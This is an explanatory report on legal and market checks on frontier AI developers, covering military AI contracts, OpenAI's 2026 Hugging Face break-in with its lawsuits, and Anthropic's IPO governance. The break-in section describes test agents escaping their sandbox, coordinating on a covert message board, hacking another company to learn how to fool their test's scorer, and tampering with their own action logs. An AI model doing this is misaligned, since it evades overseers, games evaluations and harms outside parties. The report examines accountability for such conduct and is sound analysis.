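# Checks on AI companies, and what remains of them in secret state programs

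## The checks on an AI company and how state work changes them

An accountability channel, or check, is a way for an organization's staff or people outside it to learn of its failures and impose consequences for them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, face seven main checks. Injured people can sue them, insurers can refuse to cover them, business customers and investors can withdraw their money, employees can quit or speak out, journalists can publish what they find, and regulators can issue orders and fines. A government that does similar work faces different rules. It decides which lawsuits to allow against itself, it can make disclosure a crime, and it is funded by taxes instead of sales. Since 2025 the leading developers have taken on a growing amount of work for the US military, some of it secret, and it is unclear how many of the seven checks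 still work there. Most of the relevant law is American because most of the leading developers are American companies.

### How the seven checks work

Injury suits mostly rest on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages. An employer is ordinarily liable for its employees' torts. *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023), a legal guide for members of Congress, describes two purposes of tort law: compensating injured people and deterring others from causing injuries. A lawsuit can also uncover much more evidence than the plaintiff started with, because once it gets past the early stages, the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question staff under oath.

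Insurers pay many of the resulting claims, so they have reason to ask about a company's precautions before selling it a policy, and to exclude risks they dislike or charge more for them. Business customers can switch to a rival or write conditions into a contract. Investors can sell, and the shareholders of a listed company can sue if it misled them. Employees are often the first to know about a failure. They can object internally, tell an outsider or leave for a competitor, and departures hurt a company that hires from a small pool of specialists. Journalists tell everyone else who can act against the company what happened, though they cannot fine it or award damages themselves.

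Regulators have only the powers a legislature gives them, and federal regulators still have few over frontier AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House has also asked developers to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release, but Semafor reported that it does not plan to publish the details. Semafor's columnist found the secrecy unhelpful and suspected that the government did not yet have much of a method.

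Each of the seven checks needs information about the failure, someone entitled to act on it, and a penalty that falls on the responsible body. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test and made unauthorized changes there. It was the third major developer to report such a breach, after Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). After the disclosure, the victim could consider a lawsuit, a customer could ask for assurances, and an insurer could reconsider its price. None of that could have happened if Meta had kept quiet and the victim had noticed nothing. The disclosure would also have mattered much less if the victim had no right to sue, or if Meta could have passed the bill to someone else.

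### Sovereign immunity and its exceptions

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody may sue a state without its consent. Until the mid-twentieth century, it protected the US government from nearly all tort suits. A pedestrian run over by a careless federal driver could, in practice, only ask Congress for a private bill, a law that compensated one person. In 1946 Congress consented to many suits over the negligence of federal employees by passing the Federal Tort Claims Act. Contino and Kuersten put payments under the Act at about $525 million in fiscal year 2022, and describe one award of more than $100 million over FBI misconduct that sent several innocent men to prison.

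So people can sue a state over injuries, but the Act has many exceptions, and several matter a great deal for military AI.

The broadest is the discretionary function exception, which keeps the government immune from suits over its officials' policy choices. Courts ask whether the employee had a choice and whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. If the answer to both is yes, the suit fails, even if the official chose badly. Contino and Kuersten illustrate the test with two cases. In one, a prisoner stabbed by gang members argued that officials should have housed him separately. The rules allowed separation but did not require it, so the court rejected the claim. In the other, a plaintiff who said he had caught polio from a vaccine alleged that the government had licensed it without receiving test data that the regulations required. The officials had no discretion to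 skip that step, so the exception did not block the suit.

For AI, the test would depend heavily on how an agency words its rules. An official who deploys an untested model has probably exercised discretion if the agency only recommends testing, but has none if a binding rule requires it. An agency that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep its testing rules loose. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that often sues the government, argues in *Federal Tort Claims Act* that courts have stretched this exception well beyond what Congress intended. Defenders of the exception reply that judges are poorly placed to second-guess policy, and that officials who fear damages may choose what is safest for the Treasury over what is best for the public.

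The combatant activities exception bars claims that arise from combat by the armed forces in time of war. Courts generally read it as meant to spare commanders the worry of civil suits. A separate exception covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the careless decision was made in an American office. In one case, Air Force officials in California approved a family's travel to a base in Spain with substandard medical facilities. The mother gave birth prematurely there, and doctors later diagnosed her daughter with cerebral palsy. The family could not sue, because the injury happened in Spain. Both exceptions would apply to a foreign bystander whom an American targeting system misidentified in wartime. American soldiers could not sue either, because since 1950 the Supreme Court has barred suits over injuries incident to military service.

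All of these rules take away someone's right to act. The Act also softens the penalty when a claim succeeds. Winners collect from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, so the money generally does not come from the budget of the office that made the mistake. The employees at fault do not pay either, because federal law shields them from personal liability for torts within the scope of their jobs.

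Congress can lift the immunity. In 2022, it allowed people who had lived or worked around contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base, to sue over exposures between 1953 and 1987. By then, the most recent of these exposures were 35 years old. The U.S. Code (2023) prevents the government from invoking the discretionary function exception in these cases, but it still bars claims arising from combatant activities and awards of punitive damages.

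### Classification

Classification legally restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. It withholds the information that every check starts from. People who never learn that a government program caused an injury will not file a claim. Even those who do learn may be unable to prove it, because the government can ask a judge to keep evidence out of court under the state secrets privilege.

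Ashley Deeks, a law professor, writes in *The Double Black Box*, an essay for the website Just Security, that classification hides national security decisions from the public and that AI models are opaque even to the officials who rely on them. An overseer with full clearance might therefore read the whole file and still not know why a system recommended a particular target.

Journalists can learn something about military AI work by requesting records, but much of what they have received is redacted. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory paid more than $100,000 to a company that does generative AI work for the government. The documents the laboratory released about its generative AI test were whole pages of redactions. The Intercept obtained more by suing the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense,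 which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025). Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers from that suit, many of them heavily redacted. The Pentagon blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of one OpenAI document, so the public can't tell what kind of oversight it provides.

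The Pentagon itself blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers its mission in an October 2026 memo, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026).

### Three degrees of state involvement

How much of this applies to a given AI system depends on who does the work. In the simplest arrangement, a company sells the state a product that it also sells to others. The company still has investors, insurers, staff and other customers who can all react if something goes wrong, but they can no longer see how the state uses the product.

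A contractor doing work the state directs can sometimes escape a lawsuit by showing that the government specifically ordered or approved what it did, a protection called the government contractor defense. The government may also have promised to pay what the contractor owes to injured people, which is called indemnification. *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) describes this alongside contractors' legal defenses. An indemnified company has less to fear from a lawsuit and less need of a private insurer. The contractor's employees may hold security clearances, and can face prosecution if they tell a journalist about a classified problem.

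When the state does the work itself, there are no shareholders who can sell their stock and usually no insurer. People can sue only if the state consents, and any regulator is part of the same government as the program. Dissatisfied staff can resign, but the program will not lose sales over it.

By December 2026 frontier AI had moved some way along this scale. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DW reported that on May 1, 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists Oracle as an eighth. Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute over limits on military use.

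The contracts involve more than selling software. Biddle reports that under the 2025 deals the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that include "warfighting", and that a February 2026 amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that this was a draft and that the final contract has no such language. They may well be right, but outsiders cannot check because the Pentagon redacted the corresponding text in the later version. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while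 OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own.

This puts frontier AI somewhere between a sale and work directed by the state. The companies still trained the models and sold versions of them to other customers, but they also built things the military ordered.

### Why war matters

War weakens the checks further. Courts already defer to the executive branch on most national security questions, as Deeks notes, and in wartime more questions count as national security. The combatant activities exception can also bar claims over harm far from the battlefield. After the 1991 Gulf War, an Army sergeant sued over serious birth defects in his child, who was conceived after he came home. He attributed the defects to toxins in Saudi Arabia combined with medications and shots from the Army. The court held that the claim arose from wartime activities and was barred.

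More is also kept secret in state work, because more facts become useful to an enemy. Even a supplier may not know what its product did. Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. According to Biddle, Amodei did not know.

Delay also starts to look risky. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has argued that relying on a single AI supplier was a mistake because the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week, and troops could get stuck with one that had fallen behind (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The worry is reasonable, but careful testing is hard to fit in when models change that often. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that the military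 is adopting AI faster than anyone is reckoning with its dangers, and that neither the public nor legislators can see much of what it buys. The pressure to move fast can exist even without a shooting war. According to Axios, until the spring of 2026 the White House favored rapid AI development without guardrails to beat China.

### Two opposite expectations

One view is that state programs will escape most of the checks that restrain companies. EFF, a digital rights group, argued after a 2024 White House memorandum on AI that private AI systems and national security agencies are each hard to scrutinize, and that combining them would make scrutiny of both harder. Immunity and classification strongly support this view. A company that hides a failure risks a lawsuit, a leak or a falling share price, while an agency has no share price and can often hide a failure legally.

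People on the other side argue that the checks on companies are weak. EFF itself points out that most people affected by companies' automated decisions never learn that a computer made them, so they can't appeal. Investors may tolerate a risk that falls mainly on other people. A democratic state answers to voters and to a legislature that can demand secret files and cut budgets. It also has inspectors general, who investigate their own agencies. Some people on this side also think that companies should not decide how a country fights. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept she worried that private corporations were making wartime decisions that belong to the state. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) goes much further and calls for the government to take over the developers.

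If the first view is right, failures in secret programs should surface late, mostly through outsiders, and have few consequences for the responsible agency. If the second is right, inspectors and legislators should find many of them early and be able to force repairs. Deeks is somewhere in between. She wants to rely heavily on Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers, but says that thin staffing, limited expertise and politics hold Congress back. As of April 2026, Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI, Axios reported. Deeks would therefore add some less traditional checks, including foreign allies and technology companies, which can attach conditions to the help the government needs from them. Companies can act as a check only while the state buys from them, since an agency that trained its own models would have no supplier to turn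 it down.

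## The OpenAI break-in of 2026: lawsuits and regulators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that acts on a computer by itself, for example by running programs or sending requests over the internet. These agents were supposed to stay inside isolated test environments, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI did not find out about the break-in until about a week later. California sued OpenAI within four months of the break-in.

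### How OpenAI found out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. To measure what the models could do without restrictions, OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that the company never planned to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

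OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the trouble to May, when agents that should have been working separately began leaving each other messages on an improvised message board. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed some of this messaging, and also that the agents had internet access they should not have had. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the security team repaired the system that the agents had been misusing. The repair happened to wipe the message board, which the people leading the response did not know existed, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had rebuilt the board, and by July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's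 systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. It found on July 20 that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on July 21.

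In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI instead credits its July 19 alert. The difference bears on whether OpenAI would have caught the problem without its victim's help. Hugging Face's announcement came three days before the alert, so OpenAI at least had a known attack to compare its own records with.

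### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and let them talk to staff. They published 91 pages on August 26, the same day OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

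The investigators found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out a general way to produce the answers within hours of finding each other, but they thought the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. Some also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. In August, it gave the same motive as the investigators and added that the effort was pointless, because its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the answer.

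Outsiders helped correct the company's first explanation within five weeks, but they could examine only what OpenAI allowed. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the agreement covered the agents' behavior and essentially only the week of July 7 to 13. It left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the planned fixes. The investigators therefore did not address whether OpenAI should have stopped the test in June, which is probably the first question a court would ask.

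OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the engagement, according to METR (2026). The investigators kept the right to state whether they thought important material was missing. They took no payment, which removes one conflict of interest. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents. Developers can currently choose not to invite such an investigation.

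### The states step in

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can usually demand documents from a company under consumer protection law before filing a suit. In August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more information. Their knowledge of the incident was limited. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one that OpenAI had "released", though the main model involved was an internal prototype.

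On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, one of its sixteen requests was for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. Such a list would lead investigators to the best witnesses. It could also make employees more reluctant to object in writing, especially those who want to avoid a state investigation.

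California had more leverage than most states. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 in exchange for binding safety commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September, and his office served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

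### California's suit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's nonprofit and for-profit arms, in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. He relies on two legal theories.

The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, even when no competitor is involved. Bonta argues that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while it was ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The law is useful to a regulator because the attorney general can sue without first finding a customer who lost money.

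The second theory is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. It first covered things like blocked roads and foul smells, and states have since stretched it to cover products. California counties and cities used it against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. The argument is ambitious because a nuisance case usually concerns harm the community can already see, while much of the danger here lies in future accidents.

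The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and cites this to show that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated incident. It says other targets included databases of code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. The opening pages do not define a loss of control or grade the 80 cases by severity, so the number could include some minor episodes. OpenAI had written in July that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, which is compatible with many smaller incidents.

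Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also wants it to repay money that people and organizations lost, and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents counts once, the penalty is $200,000 for each defendant, trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If each misled customer counts, a million customers would bring it to $2.5 billion. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests models might be worse for the company than either penalty.

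Much of the complaint's opening accuses OpenAI of withholding information. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages that it had sent to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026) reports the same accusation in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The lawsuit also helps the state get this information, because a judge can now order OpenAI to hand over documents and penalize it for refusing.

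OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation and its stronger safeguards, and said that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The first point has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta reported breaches of their own, and METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mostly on other AI systems or on written instructions to keep test models in line. But American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless, so following common practice helps a defendant but doesn't decide the case. OpenAI's claim of transparency is harder to assess, because the state and the company disagree about what OpenAI withheld, and the public can't see that material. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

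### How an injury suit works

The state suit is about risk to the public, while most private suits against OpenAI allege harm to specific people. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

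To win on negligence, the parents must first show that OpenAI had a legal duty to take reasonable care for Adam's safety. Manufacturers normally owe this duty to foreseeable users of their products, and OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT. The parents must then show that the company failed to take that care.

The parents also claim that ChatGPT had a design defect. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The parents don't have to prove carelessness for this claim, and they can argue that a safer design was available, such as one that reliably ended conversations about self-harm. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech rather than a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, another chatbot company, over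 the death of a 14-year-old, but that was an early ruling and other courts don't have to follow it.

Causation may be the hardest thing for the parents to prove. They have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death of their son, Adam. OpenAI has answered that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he broke the company's terms of use. A jury would have to decide what would have happened if the chatbot had responded differently, which nobody can know for certain.

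A suit that survives the early motions moves to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and testimony before any verdict. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a similar case, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, into one week. The allegation relies partly on an employee's later account. Through discovery, Lines' lawyers could ask for the test results and managers' emails about the schedule. Discovery is also unpleasant for plaintiffs. In *Raine*, OpenAI's lawyers asked the family for a list of people who had attended Adam's memorial service.

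The number of these cases is growing quickly. In December 2025 the law firm McGuireWoods published *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, an alert that uses the suit over the suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin to warn technology developers about new product liability theories. By October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had brought about sixteen suits, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). California's courts have combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding.

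None of the chatbot injury cases appears to have reached a verdict. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits in January 2026, which avoided a trial but left the main legal questions open. Driver-assistance software, if it counts as AI, has led to verdicts. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash that involved its Autopilot system. AI companies and their insurers still have to guess what losing a chatbot case would cost.

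### The other government suits

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. In its ten-count complaint, the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of rushing a harmful product to market while assuring users that it was safe. New York and Colorado are among the leaders of a separate multistate investigation, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

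Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They used the same outside lawyers and much of the same text, but each filed in its own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, about a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage violence and suicide. Bernard and Hendrix note that the suits also cite the Hugging Face attack, and that Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

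In Canada, British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report violent activity by the perpetrator of a school shooting, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

With so many courts involved, OpenAI can't end the matter by winning one case or persuading one regulator to back off. It may also face contradictory orders.

### Is liability a good fit for AI?

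Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks lawsuits are a poor fit for frontier AI. Frontier models are general-purpose, so a developer can't foresee everything users will do with them. Courts decide what counted as reasonable care only after something has gone wrong, and juries without technical training may reach different answers in different states. In response, a developer might restrict useful features or spend money on legal protection that does little for safety. In 2025, Ball proposed that private bodies, licensed and supervised by the government, should certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from suits over their customers' misuse of the models.

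Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants stricter AI liability, replies that developers know much more about their models than regulators do, so making them pay for harm gives them a reason to use that knowledge, including on precautions that no regulator has thought of. A certifier might also become too friendly with the companies that pay for its approval.

Ball's objection is much stronger for some types of case than for others. *Raine* involves a long private exchange between a user and a general-purpose product, and reasonable people can disagree about what the developer should have done. The Hugging Face attack involved no user, since OpenAI chose the test, removed the safeguards and ran the computers, and its staff had seen warning signs. That is close to an ordinary industrial accident, which courts have handled for well over a century.

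Ball's worry about misdirected incentives is harder to dismiss when plaintiffs object to caution itself. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Antitrust law stops rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The subscribers may well lose, because public statements are not an agreement, but the suit still gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a joint pause.

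### Reporting rules and their military gaps

Incident reporting laws are meant to make companies report problems even if nobody outside has noticed them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

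SB 53 may not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Its category for loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California could argue that ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception, and that log tampering by hundreds of cooperating agents met the rest of the definition. OpenAI could answer that the agents mostly tried to fool an automatic scorer. Even a filed report would not have informed the public directly, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

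The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. A model sold to both banks and armies is still covered for its civilian uses. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not have covered an internal prototype like OpenAI's.

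SB 53 has a narrower gap. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and a secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could create such a conflict. If a federal agency ran the tests with its own staff, California could not fine it or force it to answer a subpoena in state court without federal consent. The public would then learn of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face only if the victim or the agency chose to disclose it.

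### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has changed a good deal since 2025. The dates give some idea of which changes the suits and inquiries might have caused.

| When OpenAI made or announced it | Change | Earlier suit or official inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls for ChatGPT | *Raine*, filed in August 2025 |
| July 21, 2026 | Tighter controls on research systems, at the cost of slower research | None on the break-in publicly known |
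| July 28, 2026 | Internal model deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers | None on the break-in publicly known |
| July 29, 2026 | Outside investigation by METR and Redwood | None on the break-in publicly known |
| By August 26, 2026 | Pause in some training; monitoring of models' written reasoning during more tests; stricter rules for stopping a suspicious run | Letter from 15 states and Alabama's subpoena, both in August |
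| By November 16, 2026 | Framework for finding and disclosing further misaligned behavior | California's investigation and subpoena |

The parental controls are the change most likely to have resulted from a lawsuit. OpenAI announced them about a week after the Raines sued, and Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta was "encouraged" by what the company had done after the suit. But OpenAI was also under pressure that month from regulators, senators and damaging news coverage.

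OpenAI made its July 2026 changes before any publicly known demand from a state, although Bonta says his office was engaged from the start. It is hard to tell whether state pressure prompted the August changes. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI's report followed the 15-state letter and Alabama's subpoena, but OpenAI had promised the report in July, and those states were mainly asking for information. OpenAI attributes the changes to the incident and to the abilities of Astra, its next model. Some of the changes disrupted OpenAI's work. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Responders to the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

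These dates do not rule out an effect from the threat of lawsuits. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to fix problems before anyone files a complaint, and OpenAI had already been facing injury suits for nearly a year when the break-in happened. Fear of liability could also make companies less candid, because disclosures that help other developers can also help anyone trying to prove the company was careless. In August, for example, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of models' reasoning had not covered this test, and that the current version of that monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

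In early December, California's suit was less than three weeks old and had had little time to change anything. But the investigation behind it had already brought out a figure that OpenAI's voluntary reports had not. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The public learned the figure when Bonta sued.

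## Anthropic's stock market listing: investors, customers and employees

A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its main risks in writing before the sale, even if nobody has sued it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this before it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, selling about $81 billion of shares at $83 each. The Associated Press called it the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Outsiders learned a lot about Anthropic from the process, but the new shareholders got almost no say in running the company.

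### What Anthropic had to disclose

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Investors who buy the offered shares can sue if the statement is false or misleading about something important. They don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose, and the company is liable even if it was careful. But investors can recover only their losses, and by December 4 the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. A suit over the filing would have been worth very little then, even if Anthropic had left something out.

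*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that some of its staff share this concern. Its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims. Anthropic says it may therefore become worse at measuring how safe they are.

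As the sale approached, Anthropic also added a warning to its filing on November 2 that it might soon meet its own policy's definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules. If Anthropic had stayed private, the public might have had to wait longer for this news.

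But disclosure law is meant to protect investors, so a company has to disclose a danger to the public only if it could also cost shareholders money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic also played down the danger, mentioning extinction briefly and treating misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

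Long warnings protect the company too, because courts often excuse a failed prediction that came with a specific warning. But a company may be liable if it describes something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. A federal appeals court let investor lawsuits proceed on that theory against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023.

### Who elects the board

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) give the main terms.

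| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
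| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The general vote fills the other three board seats, so the founders can choose those directors even if every other shareholder objects. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes follow the public vote.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic to its mission. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) a group of experts that would gain the power to elect a board majority over time. But according to the filing, as reported by Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It can replace directors who approve a dangerous model, but it can't block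 the release.

In early October, the trust also had not filled one of its four board seats, so its directors held three of the six occupied seats. According to loops (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties under the charter then in force, and the trust's governing agreement is not public. The board seat was still empty in late October.

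The founders and staff also have some power over the trust's choices. The board's nominating committee can object to the trust's choice for one of the four seats and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

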